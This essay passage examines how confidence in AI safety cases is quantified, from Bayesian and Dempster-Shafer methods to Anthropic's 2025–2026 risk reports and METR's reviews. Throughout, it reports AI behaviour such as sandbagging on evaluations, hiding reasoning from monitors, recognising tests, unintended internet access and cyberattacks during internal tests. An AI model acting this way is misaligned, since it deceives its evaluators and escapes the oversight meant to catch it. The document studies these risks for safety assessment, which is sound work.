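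Much of the disagreement disappears once people say which doubts their earlier confidence already allowed for. In the earlier calculation, the failed exercises had a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.1 and raised confidence from 50% to 90%. Suppose the 0.1, the probability that a skilled model fails them all, consisted of 0.04 for deliberate failure and 0.06 for poor prompting. Signs of sandbagging then raise the 0.04 to 0.39 and the total to 0.45, so confidence falls to 67%. If the testers then rule out deliberate failure, only the 0.06 is left. The likelihood ratio becomes 0.9 ÷ 0.06 = 15 and confidence rises to 94%, which is higher than before anyone raised the doubt. Someone who had never considered deliberate failure, and had attributed the whole 0.1 to poor prompting, would only return to 90%.

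On this account, refuting a foolish doubt adds almost nothing, because nobody had lowered their confidence much to allow for it. Most refutations are also incomplete. If the testers' check would catch only three-quarters of deliberate failures, about 0.10 of the 0.39 remains, and confidence ends at 85%, below where it started. This third outcome may be the usual one for doubts about sandbagging, because the available checks are imperfect.

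Barrett and colleagues do assume an increase when they discuss which doubts a developer should investigate first. Their example is a claim that the developer can detect a new kind of attack and take the system offline within seven days. Refuting a doubt about the speed of detection raises confidence in this claim from 0.17 to 0.25, while refuting a doubt about whether managers would really shut the system down raises it only to 0.20. They then calculate a priority for each doubt:

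priority = (probability that the doubt is correct + gain in confidence from refuting it) ÷ effort.

The doubt about detection scores (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6 = 1.38 and the doubt about shutdown scores (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8 = 0.85, so the developer should start with detection. All the inputs are hypothetical. Unlike a plain count, the formula distinguishes between doubts, but the gains of 0.08 and 0.03 are too small to affect the ranking much. Barrett and colleagues let developers weight each term to correct for this, and advise them to check how much the ranking depends on the weights.

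### How people find doubts

Any method based on eliminating doubts depends on someone finding the doubts that matter. Developers want their own safety cases to succeed, and Barrett and colleagues worry that this could lead them, for example, to choose test tasks that are unlikely to bring out a dangerous skill. They recommend setting people against each other, like defence and prosecution lawyers. The team writing the case first criticises its own work, partly by imagining that the case has failed and asking why. Specialists elsewhere in the company then look for flaws, and outsiders do so after them, with the team revising the case after each round. In one case they cite, an external review of a missile defence system found a risk of inadvertent launch. A participant attributed this partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe.

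A cheaper option is to ask the engineer who prepares a case to argue that the system is unsafe, an approach described in BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, then helps the engineer look for flaws. But the engineer still has the same knowledge and blind spots, so this is a poor substitute for outside review.

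Checklists can help developers notice doubts they would otherwise miss. Barrett and colleagues' checklist for safety cases about AI hacking covers faulty reasoning, uncertainty about the future, incomplete analysis and cognitive biases. Some of its questions could expose a real flaw, such as whether an evaluation cited to show that a model lacks a skill was designed on the assumption that AI systems lack it. Others are too vague to help much, because a developer can truthfully answer that it has "acknowledged that some risks remain inherently unpredictable" without having found any doubts.

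Language models can also suggest doubts. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) describes two experiments. In one, three reviewers assessed 171 doubts that a language model had generated. In the other, eight practitioners used the tool while developing safety cases. About 52% of the generated doubts stated concretely what the problem was, where it lay in the argument and why it mattered, and only about 5% were too irrelevant or incoherent to repair. The practitioners added about 32% of the generated doubts to their cases. About 23% of doubts were found only by the people, and about 30% only by the model.

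Viger argues that this is a relatively safe use of language models, because an invented doubt makes engineers too cautious rather than too confident. That is true as long as engineers treat the suggestions as questions to investigate. If they report a score, they can quickly improve it by having a model produce dozens of easily refuted doubts. The results are encouraging for a small study, but they do not show how many serious doubts both the people and the model missed. Viger's running example is a car's adaptive cruise control, which engineers understand much better than a frontier model. A frontier developer would also need some assurance that the model suggesting doubts was not hiding any, especially if it was closely related to the model under review.

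## The view that confidence is a probability calculated through the argument

A board that reads a score of 4|6 still does not know how likely the model is to be dangerous. A probability can go straight into a decision. Suppose that deployment carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe if the safety case is right and a 1 in 100 risk if it is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, combine such figures as follows:

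overall risk = P(case is right) × risk if right + P(case is wrong) × risk if wrong.

At 95% confidence in the case, the overall risk is 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 in 10,000. Most of that comes from the 5% chance that the case is wrong.

On this view, confidence is still a degree of belief, separate from any probability stated in the claim. Barrett and colleagues compare it to a weather forecaster's record. If 19 out of 20 forecasts of sunshine come true, we can be about 95% confident in the next one. A developer can often raise confidence by making a weaker claim, since "the chance of losses above $1 billion is at most 1%" is easier to support than "the model poses no cyber risk".

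### Carrying probabilities up the argument

Suppose that a claim C follows from sub-claims S₁ to Sₙ and a side-claim W. C is true whenever all of them are true, so

P(C) ≥ P(W and S₁ and … and Sₙ).

The sign is ≥ because C could be true even if the argument for it fails. In practice, people use the right-hand side as their confidence in C and then repeat the step for the next claim up.

The product method comes from the rule P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B if A is true). It assumes that the parts are independent, meaning that learning that A is true would not change anyone's belief in B. The last term is then P(B), and confidence in C is the product of the confidence in each part.

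The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubt in each part of the argument, where doubt is 1 minus confidence. The argument fails only if at least one part is false, and the chance of that is never more than the sum of the parts' separate chances of being false. Doubt in C is therefore at most the sum of the doubts in its parts. This inequality holds however the parts depend on each other, although Barrett and colleagues say that this method also assumes independence. The method is pessimistic, because the bound is exact only when no two parts could be false together.

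They apply both methods to the seven-day shutdown claim mentioned earlier, which has three sub-claims. All the figures are hypothetical.

| Sub-claim | Confidence given its evidence |
|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within one day. | 0.6 |
| The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection. | 0.9 |
| The developer takes the system offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false. | 0.8 |

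The side-claim is that the three steps follow one another without delay. If that claim and the evidence are beyond question, the product is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.43. The doubts of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2 add up to 0.7, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a lower bound of 0.30. The true figure could be as high as 0.60 if the other two steps always succeed whenever detection does. Uncertainty about how the steps depend on one another is therefore enough to leave a range from 0.30 to 0.60.

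In practice, side-claims are uncertain. Barrett and colleagues assign a confidence of 0.8 to the absence of delays, and 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 to the side-claims that link each sub-claim to its evidence. Multiplying all seven figures gives 0.17. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the lower bound is 0, which is uninformative.

They then ask how much confidence each part needs for the whole argument to reach 95%. If all seven parts are equally strong, each needs about 99.3% under either method, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95 and seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. The two methods nearly agree because they differ much less when confidence is high. A complete safety case might have 100 parts, and each would then need about 99.95%. It is hard to imagine anyone having good reason to be that sure that executives would shut down a profitable system within a day.

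Both methods also seem to put thorough developers at a disadvantage. If a developer writes out a side-claim it had previously omitted, the calculation gains another factor below 1 and confidence falls, even though the argument is now clearer. Part of this fall is justified, because the earlier figure treated the side-claim as certain. But breaking an argument into smaller, better-supported steps should also make an assessor surer of each step, and the calculation reflects this only if the assessor remembers to raise the figures. Assurance 2.0 allows manual adjustments for this purpose, but Barrett and colleagues criticise them as ad hoc.

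An undercutting defeater lowers the confidence assigned to a side-claim. The third sub-claim rests on the shutdown drill described earlier. If staff might not follow the protocol under pressure, confidence that the drill was representative might fall from 0.7 to 0.35, which would halve the product from 0.17 to 0.09. If the drill turned out to be worthless, the product would be 0. That makes sense as the probability that the argument succeeds, but not as the probability that the claim is true, because the staff might still act in time.

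Such a doubt is also easy to count twice, because someone who estimates the probability of the sub-claim given the drill may already have allowed for the drill being unrepresentative. Barrett and colleagues attach this defeater to the side-claim, but when they imagine refuting it, they leave the side-claim at 0.7 and raise the other figure instead.

### Asking a panel of language models

Some leaf claims, such as the claim that a model scored below a certain level on a test, follow directly from the evidence. Others need a forecast about people or events. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert judgement to keep an important role, because much of the uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge. However, experts are expensive and disagree with one another.

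Barrett and colleagues tried using language models as the experts in an adapted version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Their panel was 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, each playing one of 40 roles, such as a macroeconomist or a policy analyst. The panel stopped when the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final average gave more weight to experts whose answers had changed less between rounds.

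The validation used 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, all of which had appeared after the model's training data ended and had since been resolved. The panel was better calibrated than the website's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often the events happened. This is a good result, especially because some of the human forecasts were made more than six months after the training data ended and could draw on later news. The panel also tended to be wrong more often when it disagreed more, although this pattern just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

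The panel then estimated the probability that each of eight doubts about the published hacking case was correct. It put seven of them between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that a model would scheme to get around fine-tuning, at 19%. Over ten repetitions, the estimates for each doubt had a standard deviation of only 4 to 7 percentage points.

That stability makes the numbers reproducible, but they could still be wrong, because fifty copies of one model share the same training and can all make the same mistake. Many of the doubts are also much vaguer than a Metaculus question. No date or event would settle whether "cyber risks may outpace monitoring", so nobody can check the panel's 71%. Most importantly, the validation provides little evidence about accuracy at the very high probabilities that safety cases need. Forecasts made with 99.3% confidence should be wrong about 7 times in 1,000, so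 a test with 100 questions is too small to show whether they are that accurate. The panel also gave less extreme probabilities than the human forecasters. A stronger model than GPT-4o-mini would probably forecast better, but testing it at 99.3% would still take thousands of resolved questions. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to use human experts for now, perhaps with help from language models.

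### Choosing a formula to fit the argument

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the product or the sum of doubts for general use, although both come from their own earlier work. They object that these methods almost always give a very low figure for the top-level claim and take little notice of how the argument works. They now choose a formula according to how the sub-claims relate to each other. Their example has three sub-claims with confidence of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

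| Relation between the sub-claims | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All necessary, dependence unknown | 1 − sum of doubts | 0.55 |
| All necessary and independent | Product | 0.61 |
| Each depends on the ones before it | Product of conditional probabilities (0.9, 0.89 and 0.95) | 0.76 |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the concerns | Average | 0.85 |
| Each supports the whole claim independently | 1 − product of doubts | 0.997 |

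The choice of formula can therefore matter more than the figures put into it. For the shutdown claim, Bloomfield and Rushby choose the third relation, because the developer cannot respond to an attack before detecting it. They argue that the sub-claims are already conditional in this way, so the ordinary product is exact. That is true only if whoever estimated the 0.9 assumed the developer had already detected the attack in time. Such a developer is probably more competent than average, so the right figure might be higher.

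The average is the most doubtful of these formulas. In the hacking example, suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the model poses no unacceptable risk of conventional attacks and 50% confident of the same for novel attacks. If conventional attacks account for 90% of the concern, the weighted average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86%. But the top-level claim requires both sub-claims to be true, so its probability cannot be more than 50%. Averaging works when exactly one of several situations will arise and the claim is about what happens then, but not when the claim is that the model is safe in all of them. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that they have moved a long way from the standard probability of a conjunction, and describe their figure as the share of concerns that the argument eliminates. The 86% is reasonable as a measure of progress, but a board should not put it into the formula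 for overall risk.

### Two arguments for one claim

A developer can also support a claim with two separate arguments, which engineers call legs. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, the claim is that a program contains no unreachable code, and the developer is 95% confident of this from testing and 90% confident from automatic code analysis. If the doubts are independent, the combined doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%, and confidence rises to 99.5%.

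They then multiply by 90% for the side-claim that the two legs are diverse and independent enough, which gives 89.5%. This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so adding good evidence has made the case look worse. Multiplying would be right only if both legs became worthless when they were not independent, but testing would still justify 95%. Allowing for this gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

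Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, examined the independence assumption more carefully. In their example, two legs support the claim that a safety system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands. One leg is a run of 4,602 tests without a failure, and the other is a successful verification of the software against its specification, ideally by logical proof. Either leg could mislead, because the specification might be wrong, and so might the test oracle, which decides whether each test has passed.

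For one set of beliefs, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 0.12. Multiplying the two doubts gives 0.014, but the correct doubt from both legs together is 0.045, about three times as much. Multiplication gives too low a figure mainly because it counts the starting confidence twice. On Littlewood and Wright's figures, the expert was already about 80% confident before seeing any evidence, so each leg reduced the doubt from 0.20 to 0.12, not from 1 to 0.12.

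A second leg helps even less when the same mistake could undermine both legs. In another of their examples, the oracle has a 1 in 8 chance of being wrong if the specification is right, but 1 in 2 if the specification is wrong. Testing alone leaves a doubt of 0.074, and adding the verification reduces it only to 0.062.

### Bayesian networks

Littlewood and Wright obtained these results from a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node represents something uncertain, such as whether the oracle is correct, and arrows show which nodes directly affect the probabilities of others. The analyst supplies a table of probabilities for each node given the nodes that point to it. When evidence about a node arrives, software uses Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities of the other nodes.

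A network represents an undercutting defeater as another possible cause of the evidence. In the break-in example, one node is whether the model has the skill and another is whether it hides any skill it has, with arrows from both to the test result. Suppose a skilled model has a 0.44 chance of hiding its skill. A skilled model that hides its skill fails every exercise with probability 0.9, the same as an unskilled model, while one that doesn't fails them all with probability 0.1. The overall probability that a skilled model fails them all is then 0.44 × 0.9 + 0.56 × 0.1 = 0.45. This is the figure used earlier for a model that shows signs of sandbagging, so the network gives the same 67% confidence. Even if a skilled model were certain to hide its skill, confidence would fall only to the 50% it started from, because the network, unlike the product method, does not treat the loss of evidence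 as evidence of danger.

Networks can also reveal effects that are hard to see in an ordinary argument. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, an expert's confidence in the claim falls from 99.6% to 66.8% after 17,921 tests without a failure. The expert had expected a correctly specified system to fail about seven times in that many tests, which is well within the limit of 1 in 1,000. The perfect record therefore raises the probability that the oracle is faulty from 0.6% to 47%. Confidence in the claim falls too because, in this example, a faulty oracle usually goes with a faulty specification, and a system built to a faulty specification probably fails often.

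If an AI model fails every exercise, including some that weaker models pass, the most likely explanation may be a broken scoring script or deliberate failure. An evaluator who simply counts failed exercises as evidence of inability would miss this.

The drawback is that a network needs a lot of information. Littlewood and Wright's network has only six nodes, yet they needed 12 separate parameters to analyse the case in which both legs succeed. A safety case may have thousands of steps and pieces of evidence. Software cannot build a useful network directly from the argument, because arguments do not record how their parts depend on each other. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend networks only for the steps with complicated dependencies, which seems a sensible compromise.

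### Separating disbelief from ignorance

A single probability cannot distinguish between someone who knows nothing about a claim and someone who has strong evidence on both sides, since both might say 50%. Dempster-Shafer theory divides an opinion into three parts that add up to 1: belief that the claim is true, disbelief, and uncertainty. The first person would have 0 belief, 0 disbelief and 1 uncertainty, while the second might have 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1. The theory also defines a claim's plausibility as 1 minus disbelief, so belief and plausibility act as lower and upper limits.

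The theory can directly represent the difference between undercutting and rebutting defeaters. Suppose the failed break-ins justify a belief of 0.8 that the model lacks the skill, with an uncertainty of 0.2. If signs of sandbagging halve the assessor's trust in the test, belief falls to 0.4 and uncertainty rises to 0.6, but disbelief stays at 0. If an outside tester gets the model to break into a realistically defended network, most of the opinion moves to disbelief. Separating uncertainty from disbelief suits safety cases because ignorance alone is a reason not to deploy.

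Combining opinions is harder. Dempster's original rule assumes independent sources and rescales the result when they conflict. Critics have proposed many replacements, so the result depends on which rule the analyst picks. Bloomfield and Rushby reject the whole approach for Assurance 2.0. They say the approach combines checking the logic, weighing the objections and measuring the strength of the argument, which should be separate tasks.

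fortiss' *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases* describes software that calculates belief, disbelief and uncertainty from the number of defeaters a developer has ruled out (15 out of 29 in its example). The output looks more informative than 15|29, but it has the same problems as the count.

### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

The main critics of these methods are two NASA researchers, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway. In their 2016 report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, also published as a journal article in 2017, they reviewed 12 proposals. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the original examples where they could, changed them slightly, and found implausible results for nine of the proposals.

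In one counterexample, Graydon and Holloway apply a Dempster-Shafer method by Ayoub and colleagues to a safety argument covering 21 hazards. When there is good evidence that the developer has dealt with each hazard, the method gives 0.801 support for the top-level claim. Graydon and Holloway then undermine the evidence for one hazard, reducing its support from 0.8 to 0.05. Support for the top-level claim falls only to 0.765, so the argument still looks acceptable although one hazard is probably uncontrolled. They then describe 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence. Support falls to 0.079, and the method rejects the argument.

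The product method avoids the first of these errors but produces the opposite one. A single hazard at 0.05 would correctly bring the whole case below 0.05. But 20 independent hazards with good support of 0.8 each would give a product of about 0.01, and merging 19 of them into one hazard, also at 0.8, would raise it to 0.64. Both methods can give badly wrong results because of how someone happened to divide up the hazards.

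Another counterexample uses a Bayesian network with the same generic structure for every step of an argument. When confidence that the list of hazards is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence that the system is safe falls only from 90.0% to 86.4%, which is more confidence than anyone who completely distrusted the list would have.

Graydon and Holloway found very little evidence that the methods normally work, and they argue that a defender who dismisses these cases as unusual would need studies to show it. One method was tested in an experiment with 31 master's students, but its designers apparently used the same data to tune and test the method. In a survey about another, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, but this shows only their opinion of it. Graydon and Holloway suggest more demanding tests of whether different people get similar results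 from the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system get similar figures, and whether systems with higher figures have fewer accidents. The last test will be very difficult for frontier AI because there are few systems and the worst accidents have not happened.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method would not produce these results, because they calculate probabilities only after checking that an argument is logically sound. No assessor would accept a sub-claim with 5% support as true, so the case with the undermined hazard would fail before anyone calculated a probability. This reply answers the example well but is less helpful for frontier AI, because it limits the calculation to cases that have passed a standard that perhaps no frontier AI case can meet. It also does not show that the calculated probabilities are accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby admit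 that the probabilities in one of their examples were "plucked from the air".

### What the exercise is good for

A more modest defence is that the calculation shows where an argument is weak, even if nobody should trust the final number. Barrett and colleagues reach this conclusion, and the example with the invented probabilities supports it. In that example, Bloomfield and Rushby model a software test as a Bayesian network and find that an incorrect program would still have a 33% chance of passing, partly because of a test oracle that the original argument had assumed was correct. When they add a check that the specification is clear enough to test against, the probability falls to 13%. The exact figures matter less here than the finding that someone should examine the oracle.

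The product method can do something similar with very rough inputs. Raising a factor by 0.1 increases the product most when that factor is the lowest, so a developer deciding what to improve only needs to rank the factors correctly. In the shutdown example, the lowest figures are 0.6 for detecting attacks and 0.7 for whether the drill was realistic. An assessor who gave 0.5 and 0.65 instead would set the same priorities but reach a quite different confidence in the final claim.

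Comparisons between two safety cases are much less reliable. If one developer lists 20 hazards and another groups the same hazards into five, their figures could differ greatly even if the models are equally safe. A regulator could reduce this problem by requiring the same argument structure, but the developers would still need to estimate the leaf probabilities in the same way.

Decision-makers may also take a number too seriously, although words can be misread. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of each problem. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, officials interpreted the words "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure and which a clearer, numerical estimate would have helped avoid. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, managers relied on numerical risk estimates that were too low, while engineers had serious concerns about how its seals would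 perform in the cold. A board that receives a figure for an AI model should therefore also see which leaf claims contribute most of the doubt, who made the estimates and how much the result changes when those estimates change.

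## The view that the whole case should be weighed by expert judgement

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses judgement rather than any of these methods to reach the ratings in its risk reports. Its staff gather many kinds of evidence, consider the doubts about it and choose a phrase such as "very low" or "low". METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of the reports and also relies on judgement.

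The February 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates four kinds of catastrophic risk:

| Risk | Rating |
|---|---|
| A model sabotages an organisation that uses it | Very low but not negligible |
| Models automate research and dangerously speed up technical progress | Very low |
| Models help people make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Models help people make new chemical or biological weapons | Low, but with substantial uncertainty |

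METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) uses a more explicit scheme. The reviewers judge the reasoning and information behind each claim, say whether they agree with it, and sort their criticisms by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the main conclusion of Anthropic's report. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but doesn't change the conclusion, and a critical issue probably affects the conclusion. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The final version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, and METR still agreed with Anthropic's rating. Under Assurance 2.0, just one of those 12 issues could have left the top-level claim unsupported.

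### The case for judgement

The evidence in these reports has no common unit. In the 2025 pilot (Anthropic, 2025), it included capability tests, audits for bad behaviour, experiments on models trained to misbehave, observations of released models, comparisons with older models and descriptions of safeguards. A formula would need a probability for each, and Anthropic says its staff did not understand the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a precise estimate.

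The pieces of evidence also affect one another. If a model is too unreliable to carry out a complicated plan, it is probably too unreliable to hide one, so an audit that found no dangerous goals deserves more trust. A Bayesian network could represent these links, but its probabilities would be guesses.

An expert can also reject irrelevant evidence. Anthropic had cited how easily hidden instructions could trick Claude Opus 4 as a sign that the model could not execute complex plans. METR replied that this weakness is almost no evidence of how well a model handles complex tasks.

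These arguments do not show that experts combine the evidence well. Someone who reads six related results may count the same reassurance six times, as would happen if the results were multiplied as though independent. There is also no record of past ratings to check against outcomes, because the catastrophes in question have not happened. The arguments for expert judgement give much stronger reasons to avoid false precision than to trust the judgement itself.

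### The misalignment argument from 2025 to April 2026

Anthropic's pilot concerned sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It made three general claims about Opus 4:

- The model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks.
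- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

Anthropic then applied these claims to nine pathways to catastrophe, such as weakening safety research or escaping to outside computers. It rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

One test behind the claim about hiding, SHADE-Arena, gave the model an ordinary task and a harmful side task to complete without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 could reason in writing before acting, it always mentioned the side task, which made it easy to catch. Anthropic admitted that it was not highly confident its testers had drawn out the model's full ability. It also named four supports for its conclusion: the model's limited capabilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and the monitoring and security around it. Anthropic warned that substantially weakening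 any of these could substantially increase the risk.

METR's main disagreement was about unwritten reasoning. It thought Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal. Anthropic had disclosed that training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning. METR became slightly less confident but still considered significant sabotage risk unlikely, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

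By February 2026 that reassurance had weakened. Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. The argument now made four claims: experience with earlier models and knowledge of the training gave little reason to expect dangerous goals; an alignment assessment had found none; the model could not undermine that assessment; and the model had limited ability to reason invisibly or to complete long tasks. Anthropic also dropped leaks of company secrets from its nine pathways, leaving eight. In the pilot, leaks had been the hardest pathway to rule out, but also the furthest from direct catastrophe.

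Anthropic gave the same rating, "very low but not negligible", in a separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6. METR agreed with the rating in March but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main concern was that the alignment assessment might miss misbehaviour because the model recognised tests, and it noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. METR was more confident in the rating because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

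Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, covered a later and much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. It separately assessed the model's ability to reason invisibly, keep secrets, and act carefully and decisively. Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low.

Over these months the argument came to depend less on the models' lack of capability and more on their inability to act secretly. This is harder to test, because a model that could act secretly might also hide that ability from the testers.

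### The August 2026 decomposition

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes the structure of the argument much more explicit. It covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable model, used only inside the company, called Model 2. A post on the forum LessWrong, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, explains how Anthropic breaks down the catastrophic harm it expects from misaligned behaviour after safeguards have done their work:

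total risk = covered risk + risk through other pathways + risk from deliberately engineered misalignment.

Covered risk is the risk from misalignment that arises naturally and causes harm through one of the eight listed pathways. Anthropic divides it into three parts:

covered risk = risk from known misalignment + risk from unknown severe pervasive misalignment + risk from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment.

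Misalignment is known if there is reason to think it probably exists, and severe if it could contribute to one of the pathways. Pervasive misalignment appears across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Each part is then a product:

risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of that harm not prevented.

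Most of the eight claims supply a verbal value for one of these factors:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed examples | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No value given | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when combined with harm (Claim 4) | Included in the previous column | Low (Claim 5) |

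Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover enough of the danger. Claim 8 is that the risk from engineered misalignment is low, because a capable backdoor would be hard to hide and few people would have a motive to insert one. Claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, does not supply a value for any factor, but much of the table depends on it.

*Anthropic Risk Report*, a post on the blog thezvi, calls the equations accounting identities. They are true by definition, so they add no evidence of safety, but they show which judgements the conclusion needs. They resemble the probability calculations described earlier, but nobody can multiply "very low" by "somewhat low", so an expert still has to decide what the ratings imply together.

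Two of thezvi's criticisms concern how Anthropic divides up the problem. The first is that calling a model "context-dependent" should not reassure anyone. Such a model might misbehave only when it was confident that nobody was testing it, or when it had a lot to gain, and that could be more dangerous than constant misbehaviour. The second is that if a company lists eight dangers and prepares for those eight, its success against them is little evidence that it could handle a ninth. Safeguards that had worked against dangers their designers never considered would be better evidence for Claim 7.

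### Why several claims depend on Claim 1

Anthropic defines covert capabilities as abilities to intentionally undermine the oversight it uses to evaluate models and limit their harm. It argues that its models are poor at four things: reasoning without writing the reasoning down, leaving things out of the reasoning they do write, disguising their actions, and misbehaving only on well-chosen occasions.

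Claim 2, that known misalignment does little harm, relies partly on there being no sign of something worse behind the misbehaviour Anthropic has seen. Claim 3 relies partly on the absence of severe pervasive misalignment in earlier models. Both absences are evidence only if Anthropic would probably have noticed such problems had they existed. According to thezvi, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

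The dependence is clearest for Claim 5. For most harm from internal use, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably need several attempts, many of them where they could be monitored. It also argues that staff would detect at least one attempt and could then limit the damage. Suppose monitoring has a 10% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others. Over 30 attempts, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. If a covert model could reduce the chance per attempt to 0.5%, the chance of catching at least one would fall to 14%.

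Claim 6 is that safeguards are somewhat likely to limit the harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. Thezvi objects that if such misalignment exists, it has already escaped detection, so there is less reason to expect the safeguards to work. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities, and that the chance of unnoticed pervasive misalignment is 10% if it has them and 0.1% if it doesn't. The overall chance of such misalignment is then 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 1.1%, but in about 92% of the cases where it exists, the model has strong covert capabilities. Anyone judging Claim 6 should therefore mostly consider a model that can evade oversight, even if they think Claim 1 is probably true.

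Anthropic's evidence for Claim 1 comes largely from evaluations, and a model with strong covert capabilities might hide them during testing. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations. Thezvi still thinks the claim is probably true for current models but expects it to become less true over time.

### Why the rating rose to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models, three of which had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Thezvi treats the same events as evidence against Anthropic's confidence in its monitoring. Models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective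 review, and a model does not need covert capabilities to go unnoticed if nobody is checking the relevant records.

Anthropic kept its eight claims despite the incidents. In thezvi's account of the report, the claims implied that covered risk was very low, but Anthropic chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had increased.

If a rating stands for expected harm, it should include the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if Anthropic's reasoning is right and 1 in 100 if it is wrong. If the reasoning has a 1% chance of being wrong, the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000. If that chance rises to 5%, the risk rises to about 5 in 10,000, although the reasoning itself has not changed. A higher rating would then be the correct estimate rather than an extra margin of safety.

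Thezvi also points out that Claim 8 rules out a total risk below "low", because it rates the risk from engineered misalignment as low and a sum of risks cannot be smaller than one of its parts. Either the total was never "very low", or "low" meant something different in Claim 8 than in the final rating.

### A gap in the biological safeguards

The August report also disclosed a failure in a different part of Anthropic's safety argument. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen conversations, are supposed to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on platforms where contractors talked to the models and gave feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this failure the most serious thing in the report.

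iXBT's *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article from a Russian technology site, says the gap covered about 50,000 vetted contractors and 133 million conversations. An internal setting had turned off both the blocking and the record-keeping that might have revealed the problem. Anthropic later had a Claude model screen the conversations. It flagged 1,197 of them, 757 of which came from Anthropic's own teams, and staff closely read 62. They found no clear malicious use.

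The February report had rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible", citing the classifiers among its safeguards. The gap was still open then, and the report did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. In the terms used earlier, the discovery of the gap was an evidence defeater, because it showed that part of what Anthropic believed about its safeguards was false.

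No method of weighing evidence can allow for a specific fault that nobody has thought of. But a written side-claim that the classifiers ran everywhere people used the models would have given a reviewer something definite to check. Anthropic sensibly concluded from the discovery that other unknown problems were now more likely. This failure was separate from the change in the misalignment rating, although iXBT's article conflates the two.

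### METR's October review

METR reviewed the August misalignment argument in October 2026. According to Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the risk report's methodology but accepted the new rating of low risk.

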